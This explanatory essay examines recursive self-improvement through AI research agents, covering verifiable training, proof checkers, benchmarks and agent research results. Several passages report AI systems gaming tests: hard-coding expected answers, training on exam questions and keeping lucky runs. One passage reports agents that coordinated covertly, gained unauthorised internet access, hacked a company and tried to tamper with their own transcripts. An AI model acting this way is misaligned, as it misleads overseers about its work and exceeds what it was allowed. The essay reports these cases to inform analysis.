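# Recursive self-improvement through AI research agents, and how a faster rate of improvement could decide who leads

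## What is the claim, and who makes it?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, which then help more. Mathematicians and philosophers have discussed the idea since the 1960s, long before anyone could try it. By 2026 AI systems wrote most of the code inside the companies that build them, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, and they carried out some of the research. Some people in the industry conclude from this that the first developer to hand AI research over to AI systems would improve faster than everyone else from then on, and that its rivals would fall further behind each month. Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, has made that argument most plainly.

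### Schmidt's version

Schmidt described the mechanism in March 2026 at the Abundance Summit, a technology conference, and The Singju Post (2026) published a transcript. In his example, a technology company with a thousand excellent AI researchers starts using AI research agents, which propose, code, run and interpret experiments with little human direction. Agents need no housing, salary or personnel department, so only electricity limits how many the company can run. Schmidt guessed "maybe a million". The agents can tell when they have made progress because AI research has clear metrics for whether a new system beats the old one. With the agents, the company improves much faster than it did with its thousand researchers alone, and Schmidt called this sharp acceleration "essentially a superintelligence moment".

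The part about rivals comes from a Bloomberg interview, probably from late 2024, when Schmidt was promoting a new book. CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI development* quotes him as saying that progress with human scientists already follows a rising slope. He said the industry believes there will at some point be non-human scientists, and that "he or she who gets there first" moves onto a much steeper slope. In the same interview he admitted that he had been wrong to think China was two to two and a half years behind the United States, because Chinese companies had since released models that rivalled the best American ones. According to CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he concluded that China had caught up or was very close. Schmidt was therefore predicting that the next lead would grow just after seeing a supposed lead disappear, which is consistent only if automated research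 changes how leads grow or shrink.

It is less clear how much of this Schmidt himself believes. He calls it the "San Francisco Consensus", because everyone he knows there believes it, and he usually reports it as other people's view. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* traces the label to April 2025. At Harvard on 1 December 2025, he predicted that self-learning systems would arrive within four years. By March 2026, he was saying that people in San Francisco expected them in two to three years.

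On both occasions he also said that it had not started. In March, after a week reviewing research on the question, he said, "It's not happening yet." He said that scientists did not agree on an approach and that the laboratory tests that worked were limited, more like demonstrations. He described the real thing as a system that someone could tell to start, learn everything and report what it had discovered, and said that no system could do that. Asked whether one of the leading laboratories would pull ahead, he guessed that the world had room for about ten companies of that size and doubted that they would stay level, but added that nobody could predict the outcome. That answer is much more cautious than the Bloomberg line about whoever gets there first.

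### From Good to the laboratories' plans

The idea is older than the companies now pursuing it. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces how later writers developed the idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, described a "seed AI" built to understand and modify itself, and did the most to spread the phrase "recursive self-improvement". The philosopher Nick Bostrom adopted the phrase in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

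Another philosopher, David Chalmers, had by then spelled out the assumption behind Good's "unquestionably", which he called the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, but nothing guarantees that this is true. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model the process as economists model research in any industry. In their models, Good's explosion may never happen, either because new ideas grow harder to find or because the loop has to wait for something that AI cannot supply. Machines would then keep designing better machines, but each improvement would take longer than the last.

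Good's picture also needs updating because the laboratories are research organisations in which people, AI agents, automatic tests and data centres all play a part. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that recursive improvement can happen in such an organisation just as well as in a single program rewriting its own code.

Several laboratories now openly pursue some version of this. In an October 2025 post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced internal goals of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of graphics processors, and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He wrote, "We may totally fail at this goal." timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) reproduces the post.

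On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the earlier target, the intern. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale a system up. The company kept the 2028 date for the automated researcher. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) explains that this system would choose its own research questions and need less supervision. OpenAI also wrote that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

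OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. This reasoning is close to Schmidt's argument, but Pachocki says in the same passage that speeding up is not necessarily the right course for the field as a whole.

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, has made no comparable promise, but its co-founder Jack Clark gave a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A month later, in June 2026, Clark and Marina Favaro wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the company was "not there yet" and that the outcome was not inevitable.

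Not every researcher at a large laboratory shares the goal of recursive self-improvement. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), at Meta, call it dangerous and possibly slow to achieve. They would rather build systems that are good at doing research with people.

### How a language model gets better

These systems are mostly large language models, which are networks containing billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a computer feeds the network text and has it predict each next word. The computer compares the prediction with the actual word, then adjusts all the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably do what a user asks.

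A second stage, post-training, makes it useful. Developers train the network further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies. For mathematics and programming, they increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, an automatic check, or test signal, grades each attempt, and the training strengthens whatever led to the successes. The test signal might be a software test that passes or a proof that a computer accepts. To make an agent, developers then connect the model to tools that let it run programs, read files and act on the results.

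Nobody writes an AI's abilities in by hand. Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed", which is why improving it takes so much experiment. A researcher thinks of a change to the data, the training method or the shape of the network, and writes the code to try it, usually on a small scale first. If the results look good, the change goes into the next large training run, where it may not work as well. According to OpenAI, people must also build the tests and supporting software and catch the bugs, and a failure at any step can hold up the whole process. Research agents would take over these jobs.

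A developer can get a better model by using more computing hardware or by using the same hardware better. Chan and colleagues count improvements in data, algorithms, code and research practice as software progress, and more or better chips as hardware progress. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, because of algorithmic progress, matching GPT-2 (OpenAI's 2019 model) at predicting text took 1/700 as much training in 2026 as in 2019. The requirement halved about every nine months.

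The distinction matters because a laboratory can put a better model to work on its own research almost at once, whereas new chips and data centres take years to build. Schmidt's company follows the software route when it switches on its agents, but it still needs computers to run them and their experiments. Pachocki observes that real advances in algorithms have tended to come from those with access to a lot of computing power.

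In Schmidt's image, the slope is the rate at which a developer's line rises on a chart of AI capability over time. If two laboratories improve at the same rate and one reaches every level six months after the other, the leader's time lead is six months. The capability gap is how much better the leader's system is on any given day, which here is half a year's progress. A single breakthrough raises the leader's line once and leaves it parallel to the follower's. A slope change makes the leader's line permanently steeper, so the gap keeps widening for as long as the follower stays on the old slope.

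### Three meanings of one phrase

People who argue about whether recursive self-improvement has begun often mean different things by the phrase. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, finds three uses. Some people, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, use it whenever a model's abilities help improve models. Others use it only when this feedback is strong enough to make growth accelerate. Favaro and Clark use it only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without people.

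The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) uses the phrase in its loosest sense, to mean "when AI systems help train their successors". Ordinary work at every leading laboratory meets that definition. So does a good deal of older technology, since engineers have long used computers to design better computer chips. We can infer little about who will lead from feedback this common.

Cunningham and colleagues offer an exact test for accelerating feedback, which they call "self-sustaining acceleration" in place of the disputed phrase. They hold fixed everything that comes from outside the loop, such as the number of human researchers and the computing power for training, and ask whether the technology's percentage growth rate rises as the technology improves. If it does, progress is accelerating on its own. If the growth rate falls, progress is fading, even though each new system may still be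 better than the last. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) instead requires the gains to continue along a whole sequence of systems, each making the next round of improvement cheaper or larger, so one impressive model that helped to build another would not qualify.

Full autonomy and acceleration can occur separately. A laboratory might hand every research task to machines and still make slower progress, because each new idea takes more effort than the last. Progress might also accelerate in a laboratory where people still choose all the questions, if agents speed up the rest of the work enough. Cunningham's survey quotes Clark distinguishing a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system designs its successor alone, from a "prosaic" one, in which the laboratories' productivity compounds.

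Schmidt defines recursive self-improvement by autonomy, as a system that learns on its own, but his example of the million agents does not quite depend on that autonomy. The example also does not show acceleration in the economists' sense. Going from a thousand researchers to a million agents is a single, enormous expansion of the workforce, which could raise the rate of progress once. For the rate to keep rising, the agents would have to improve the next generation of agents by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the work.

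### The argument in five premises

Schmidt's argument packs several claims together, and evidence for one of them is easy to mistake for evidence for all. A company might pull away from its rivals with a slope that steepened once and then held, without any runaway growth. Runaway growth might also reach several companies at nearly the same time and leave none of them far ahead. Set out separately, the premises are these:

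1. AI improves first where it has test signals, and AI research is such a field. Schmidt's agents need a metric that shows whether a new system is better. If a high score on the metric does not mean a better system, a million agents will produce a million high scores and little progress.

2. AI agents become able to do the research itself, including the choice of what to try. Favaro and Clark see large gaps remaining in exactly this kind of judgement. Without it, the thousand people who give the agents their instructions would still set the pace.

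3. Capable agents make AI research as a whole go faster. Writing code in an hour instead of a week helps less than it seems to if the experiment then waits for free computers, or if the training run takes three months.

4. The faster progress feeds on itself. Good took this step for granted. It requires each generation of systems to add more to the research effort than the rising difficulty of new discoveries takes away.

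5. The developer that gets there first keeps a lasting lead. Rivals must be unable to switch on agents of their own soon afterwards, or to copy what the leader has found, and no government may step in to stop the leader.

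## Why would software and mathematics improve first?

Schmidt's argument starts with fields where a computer can check the work. He calls a field "scale-free" if little except electricity and computers limits progress in it, and software and mathematics are the usual examples. (The word has an unrelated meaning in network science.) Schmidt's term is loose, but we can break it into conditions and check whether a field meets each one.

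### What makes a field "scale-free"

For a field to improve early, its progress cannot depend on new material from people. Language models learned most of what they know from internet text, and Chan and colleagues report that the supply of this text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. Expert demonstrations are also limited, because people may struggle to write useful examples for a system that is better than they are. In mathematics and programming, developers have got around both limits with synthetic data, which models produce themselves. A model writes many attempted solutions, and training builds on the correct ones.

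Checking which attempts are right has to be automatic, because no company could hire enough mathematicians to mark millions of proofs. Automatic checking is easiest when the work uses a small formal language. Unlike an essay or a business plan, a Python program or a formal proof consists of symbols with exact rules, so a computer can interpret each line without guessing what the writer meant.

Trials must also be cheap and fast, with no physical step. A computer can run a small set of software tests in seconds, and a data centre can run thousands of sets at once. A biologist who wants to know whether a protein binds to its target has to make the protein and wait for a result. Chan and colleagues think advances in biology might have to rely more on this kind of feedback, which is slower, noisier or costlier.

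Chess meets all of these conditions, and in 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero became far stronger at it than any person by playing only against itself. Formal mathematics comes close to meeting them. In software and AI research, only some of the work can be tested exactly. For example, a function that sorts a list has an exact test, but no test suite can determine whether people will enjoy using an app.

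### Training with an automatic check

Lean is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians. Taylor (2026) describes it in *Lean for the working mathematician* as a programming language and proof assistant for writing definitions, statements and proofs precisely. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms, and results it has already accepted. Its library, Mathlib, contains a large body of mathematics that has passed this check.

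Programmers check code with test suites, which run it on chosen inputs and compare the output with the right answer. According to Epoch AI, researchers built SWE-bench Verified, a widely used exam for coding agents, from 500 real bug fixes in twelve popular Python projects. They collected bug reports and the fixes that programmers had accepted into each project, and kept only the fixes that came with changes to the project's tests. An agent gets the bug report and the old code, and succeeds if its fix passes the tests. Developers can build training exercises from old software projects in the same way.

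Suppose a developer has a collection of theorems stated in Lean and a model that can already prove a few of them. The training program picks one theorem and has the model attempt it 64 times. The attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. Lean gives each attempt a mark, 1 if the proof goes through and 0 if it does not. Say that two attempts succeed. The average mark is then 2/64, or about 0.03, and in one common version of the method the program gives each attempt a weight:

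weight = its own mark − the average mark

The two successes get a weight of about +0.97 each, and the 62 failures about −0.03. The program then adjusts the numbers in the network to make the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures slightly less likely. It repeats this with other theorems many thousands of times. Nobody has to show the model a correct proof during this stage.

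If all 64 attempts fail, or all 64 succeed, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that theorem. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time. This set of problems changes as the model improves, because it begins to occasionally solve problems that it used to fail every time. In February 2026, while a model was still in training, OpenAI tested it on First Proof, ten research problems that mathematicians had posed as a challenge to AI. The researcher James Lee wrote that the model could solve two of them at first and then, by OpenAI's own estimate, at least three more as training continued.

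### Why the checker has to be reliable

A model that solves a certain kind of problem once in 100 attempts will almost always be wrong if it tries only once. If it makes 1,000 attempts, about ten will be right, and a perfect checker can pick them out. The chance that none is right is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or roughly 1 in 23,000. Real models tend to repeat their own mistakes, so they need more attempts than this, but the method still works. The correct answers can also serve as training material, after which the model might succeed twice in 100 attempts.

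Now suppose that the checker also accepts 5% of wrong answers. It lets through the ten right ones along with about 50 of the 990 wrong ones, so only one accepted answer in six is right. Let *p* be the share of attempts that are right and *f* the share of wrong attempts that the checker accepts. If it accepts every right answer, the share of accepted answers that are right is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

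The formula does not include the number of attempts, so if a company with a flawed checker runs a million attempts instead of a thousand, five out of six accepted answers will still be wrong.

| Wrong answers the checker accepts | Accepted answers that are right, if 1 attempt in 100 is right | The same, if 1 attempt in 1,000 is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 50% |
| 1% | 50% | 9% |
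| 5% | 17% | 2% |

The harder the problem, the more reliable the checker has to be. A test suite that works well on easy exercises can be close to useless on problems the model rarely solves, because nearly everything that passes is a fluke or a trick. Training on these results strengthens the tricks, because a trick that gets past the checker once will often do so again, while flukes differ from one problem to the next.

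One reason to expect mathematics to move ahead of software is that Lean, which checks mathematical proofs, accepts almost no invalid ones. Ordinary test suites are far less reliable because they try a program on only a few of the inputs it might receive. Lean is not perfect, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, mentions a soundness bug, which can let a false proof through.

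### The mathematics of 2026

In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found the answers online, as Olson (2025) explains in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presented ten original results that solved long-standing open problems or made substantial progress on them.

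On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results each came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the cost of that computing very roughly at $100 to $1,000. It also reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and claims to have solved special cases of another 27%.

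One of the manuscripts concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the zeros of the zeta function, the points where it equals zero. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced. According to the hypothesis, all the interesting ones lie on the centre line of a vertical strip. Until October, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at the strip's edges. The model proved that none lies in the outer eighth on either side. An AI-assisted proof of the whole hypothesis followed in November, as 张 (2026) notes in *两大AI公司同日公布"VP≠VNP"问题证明*.

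Later that month, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, about four hours apart. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant had conjectured this in 1979. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains it with two formulas, the permanent and the determinant. To find the permanent of a square table of numbers, you pick one number from each row without using any column twice, multiply the picks together, and add up the products from every possible set of picks. The determinant is the same sum, but with some products subtracted according to a fixed rule. A computer can find the determinant quickly, but the work in the best known method for the permanent keeps doubling as the table grows. The theorem means that no arrangement of additions and multiplications can make the permanent easy to compute. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*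 (Faisal, 2026) reports that a research version of Anthropic's model Claude found the company's proof, which runs to 70 pages, with roughly 73,000 lines of Lean. Tom Gur, a Cambridge researcher whom 张 quotes, said the advance went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had.

These results are consistent with the idea that AI improves fastest where a checker exists, but they don't establish it, because none of them isolates the checker's effect. Mathematics also had thousands of precisely stated open problems, which few other fields have. The October release does show why checking is useful once a model is running. The model made progress on about 9% of the problems it tried, so mathematicians would have had little use for 4,000 manuscripts without a way to tell which ones had succeeded.

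By Xena's count, about 45% of the October papers came with some Lean code. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete formal proof at 42%. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of the release. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code. A proof checker catches this kind of error, which a tired human reader can miss.

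### What a passed check leaves out

Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement, but somebody still has to check that the statement is the right one. Xena gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the statement as written is false, because 0 + 0 = 0. That false statement can't be proved, but a different mistake can turn a hard theorem into an easy one, and Lean will accept the proof. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI never said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

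The same gap appeared in December, when OpenAI posted six papers on four-dimensional spheres. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted one counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. That is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the papers also claim that infinitely many counterexamples exist.

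How much this matters depends on the length of the statement. Leech and colleagues point out that the October result on the zeta function takes nine lines to state and uses Mathlib's own definition, so there is little room for rigging. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has formally proved, rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) accept that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems, but warn that a careless rush to formalize everything is likely to do lasting damage.

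The same weakness appears in training as reward hacking, where a model scores well on a check without doing what the check was meant to measure. For example, if a programmer asks for a function that sorts any list and tests it on twenty lists, the model may write a function that stores the twenty expected answers. This function gets the same score as a function that sorts correctly, so training reinforces it just as strongly. According to Chan and colleagues, the weaknesses of today's systems include cheating on tasks and misrepresenting their own work.

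Chan and colleagues also describe a much more serious case, which they treat as an example of lost control. It began as a test in which OpenAI set about 1,200 internal agents to complete cybersecurity evaluations in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own activity.

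Code that passes its tests without cheating can also fall short. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), Parker Whitfill and three colleagues recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches, or proposed changes, written by five AI models. Most of these patches had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and they were not told whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, which shows how much such decisions vary, so METR scored the models relative to that figure. Even after this correction, about half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. On average, the models scored 24 percentage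 points lower with the maintainers than with the tests.

Maintainers rejected some of the patches for style, which does not show that the tests were wrong. Other rejected patches had broken something else or had not fixed the bug, so the tests had let wrong code through. The tests rarely rejected valid code. When the maintainers reviewed a small sample of patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 bugs, they found a valid patch for only one bug.

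METR leaves open the possibility that agents can write code that maintainers would accept. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer revises after a review, and better prompting might fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old. OpenAI argued in February 2026 that faulty tests and contamination (test material leaking into training data) had made SWE-bench Verified, which uses public code, a poor measure of the best systems, as Baker (2026) reports in *Passing tests are not enough*.

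Proof checkers cannot determine which theorems are worth proving. Lean will accept a proof that some seven-digit number is even as readily as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In October, people supplied the problems, which were valuable partly because people had spent decades working out which questions mattered. A formal check also cannot show that a result is new, and the Erdős announcement of 2025 wrongly presented known results as new.

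People must also judge what a result is worth, which takes time. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results but thought it foolish to dismiss them for that reason. He expected mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 papers to do new things with them, some of them practical. Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "The beginning, not the completion", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*.

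### Does the skill carry over?

If training on checkable tasks improved only checkable work, Schmidt's company would have AI programmers and provers but would still need people for everything else. The training might also teach models general habits, such as breaking a problem into parts, noticing a mistake and trying another route, that are as useful in law or history as in algebra. But models might mostly learn what satisfies a proof checker or a test suite. A direct experiment would give this training to one of two identical models and have experts blindly compare the two on work that no computer can grade, but the available evidence is less direct.

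Skill does seem to carry over to closely related work. In 2025 an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, a gold-medal score. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and three former Olympiad winners graded them by hand. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to develop it as a general-purpose reasoning system, not a mathematics specialist, though experts asked how far the result would generalise and wanted to know more about the method. The October manuscripts also suggest that skill carries over. More than half had no complete formal proof, yet four days after the release Leech and colleagues knew of only three withdrawals and 14 repairs. The true number of errors may be higher, because four days is little time to read 722 papers.

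METR's study contains weak evidence of something similar in software. The main improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in code quality, which the automatic tests do not grade. But Anthropic may have trained for quality in some other way, so the skill may not have spread by itself. The study's evidence against such spread is no stronger. Across all five models, maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, as we would expect if training mostly improved what the tests measure. But when METR kept only the models that had been the best of their time, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a margin of error far larger than that.

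These examples all still come from mathematics and programming. A proof in plain English can't be checked automatically, but it is right or wrong for the same reasons as a proof in Lean, and a specialist can usually tell which. There may be no agreed standard for judging a legal strategy or a research plan. One of the OpenAI researchers behind the Olympiad model told Scientific American that the tasks of a future general AI "won't be easy to judge as correct or not". Chan and colleagues think the key question about data is whether this kind of training will spread, and they accept that AI could become superhuman in mathematics and cybersecurity long before it becomes superhuman in general.

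Developers can also try to extend what can be checked. Models are now good enough at Lean that, as Taylor writes, working mathematicians can use them to verify their own papers, so more of mathematics can be checked automatically. In less exact fields, a developer can write a list of criteria and have a second model grade each answer against it. Such a grader makes mistakes, though, and the formula applies to it just as it does to a test suite. If it approves one bad answer in twenty, it is good enough for tasks that the model usually gets right. But on a task where only one attempt in 1,000 is good, 98% of the answers it approves will be bad, and good research ideas may be about that rare.

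## What can AI research agents do today?

A computer can score the results of much AI research, and agents now beat skilled people on some of this work. They do much worse when nobody supplies a score and they have to decide what is worth investigating.

### The agent's loop

Autoresearch, a 2026 project by Andrej Karpathy, is about as simple as a research agent gets. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, describe it as a short loop over the code that trains a small language model. Suppose the code takes ten minutes to train the model to a target accuracy. The agent reads the code and its notes on earlier attempts, then proposes a change, perhaps to how strongly each example adjusts the network. It writes the new code, runs the training and checks the time. If training was faster, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. If not, it discards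 the change, notes that the idea failed and tries another. At ten minutes a trial, it can run about 140 trials a day.

Training times also vary by chance. Suppose they vary by about 1% from run to run, and the agent tries 100 changes that have no effect. The luckiest will probably look about 2.5% faster. An agent that always keeps its best result will accept flukes like this one unless it repeats the promising runs.

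An agent consists of a language model and a harness, which is ordinary software that gives the model its instructions, tools and notes and starts it again after each step. Developers can improve either. Improving the harness only requires editing a program. A better harness might keep clearer notes or test several ideas at once, but it doesn't change the billions of numbers inside the model, so the model itself is no more capable. Improving the model requires training it, which costs far more, but the gains can help with everything the model does. Some of the best-known "self-improving" systems have changed only their harness.

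### Tasks with a fixed score

Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The new code has to pass the same correctness checks as the old. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

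Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so the result does not imply that real training runs would become 52 times faster. Comparing the two models is more informative because they had the same task. The comparison with people covers only one working day, and a person given a month might achieve much more than a fourfold speed-up.

OpenAI runs a similar test, called NanoGPT, on a single H100, a powerful AI chip. The score is the share of the original training time that the agent eliminates:

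score = (original time − new time) / original time

According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (a safety and capability report published with a release), the best human solution scores 72.38%, which means it trains the model about 3.6 times as fast as the original code. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model of the previous generation. But OpenAI cautions in the GPT-6 card that success on such a small system does not show that a model can design and operate a frontier training run.

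Another OpenAI test is closer to the daily work of a laboratory. It contains 41 real bugs from the company's own research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78%, equivalent to 32 of the 41, which was still below the level OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" self-improvement capability. Debugging matters because an unnoticed bug can waste a lot of computing power or make a good idea look bad.

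OpenAI also combines its self-improvement tests into a single "RSI Index", on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9%, up from 41.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) points out that the company has not published the full set of tasks or the formula that combines them. The index therefore shows that the newer model is better at these tasks, but a score of 57.9% does not mean that OpenAI is 57.9% of the way to recursive self-improvement. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible.

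### Training other models

*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests whether agents can make a model more capable, rather than just make code faster. Each agent has ten hours on one H100 GPU to raise a small language model's score on a particular exam. The model has only been pretrained, and the agent has to find or create training data, choose a method and train it. In the original study, the best agent's models averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions post-trained by the models' own developers. Some agents cheated by training on the exam questions or by submitting a finished model they had downloaded.

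Agents have improved since then. The November 2026 paper *TrainExplorer* includes results for one of the small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. The table shows how GPT-5.6 Sol did on five of the seven exams.

| Exam | Before post-training | Post-trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | Developer's own version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools (BFCL) | 0.0 | 93.5 | 84.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 21.1 | 75.0 | 82.2 |
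| Short programs (HumanEval) | 6.1 | 56.1 | 70.1 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | not given | 15.0 | 26.7 |
| Difficult user requests (ArenaHard) | 0.4 | 13.6 | 49.2 |
| Weighted average of all seven | 4.5 | 36.5 | 44.8 |

On the weighted average, GPT-5.6 Sol closed about 79% of the gap between the untrained model and the developer's version. It beat the developer at tool use and fell furthest behind on ArenaHard, whose open-ended requests have no single correct answer. Claude Opus 4.8 had almost the opposite results, with 37.2 on ArenaHard and only 47 on tool use, so the results don't consistently fit the idea that agents do best where answers can be checked exactly. The comparison also favours the agents because they can aim at one exam at a time, whereas a developer wants a single model that is good at everything.

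In OpenAI's shorter version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol was better than earlier models at preparing data and running experiments. But it often reused a few familiar strategies and could not reliably plan the whole process for different models and goals.

OpenAI has also used its models to train real products. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol received a short, rather vague prompt, found suitable training settings, chose the processors and ran the post-training of Luna, a smaller model in the same family. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks, according to Kirgis and colleagues, who also note that Luna's 81-page system card does not mention it. Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, later clarified that there were limits to what Sol had come up with on its own. Finding settings and running a script is useful engineering,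 but far less advanced than inventing a better training method. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising GPT-6 Astra's training.

### Nine agents on an open problem

The best evidence that agents can invent methods comes from an Anthropic project on a problem in AI safety. People may one day have to train systems more capable than they are, so researchers study a small-scale version in which a weak model teaches a strong one. The weak model labels the training examples, often wrongly, and the strong model learns from those labels. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6.

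Each method is scored by how much it closes the gap between the weak teacher's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model would reach if it learned from correct labels. If those are 60% and 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 70% closes half the gap and scores 0.5. The agents worked mainly on a task where the model had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. They could run experiments, share findings on a forum, and submit answers for scoring as often as they liked.

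Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000. One agent checked whether examples the strong model treated as similar also had similar labels. It used this check and a few other signals to pick out the more trustworthy half of the data, and training on that half alone scored 0.75.

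The comparison was somewhat uneven because the researchers tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The researchers also helped the agents choose directions. When each agent was assigned a different starting idea, the group progressed faster and achieved a better final result. Without those assignments, the agents soon converged on a few approaches. The agents also found shortcuts, such as rerunning a method with different random settings and keeping the luckiest result.

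A method that relies on the quirks of one dataset may be useless elsewhere. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. Wen and colleagues then took a method that had scored 0.78 in the original test and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily have been chance. They tried only one method and suspect that they set up the transfer poorly. The result is therefore weak evidence that agents' discoveries fail at scale, though the project has not yet produced any evidence that they work there.

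### Research without a score

The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, works on research questions that have no agreed way to measure the answer, as is usually the case at the start of a project. Sakana AI says it generates ideas, runs experiments, writes papers and reviews them. *Nature* published the research on the system in March 2026. The team had earlier entered three papers the system had written in a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, where the reviewers did not know who had written each paper. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as agreed in advance.

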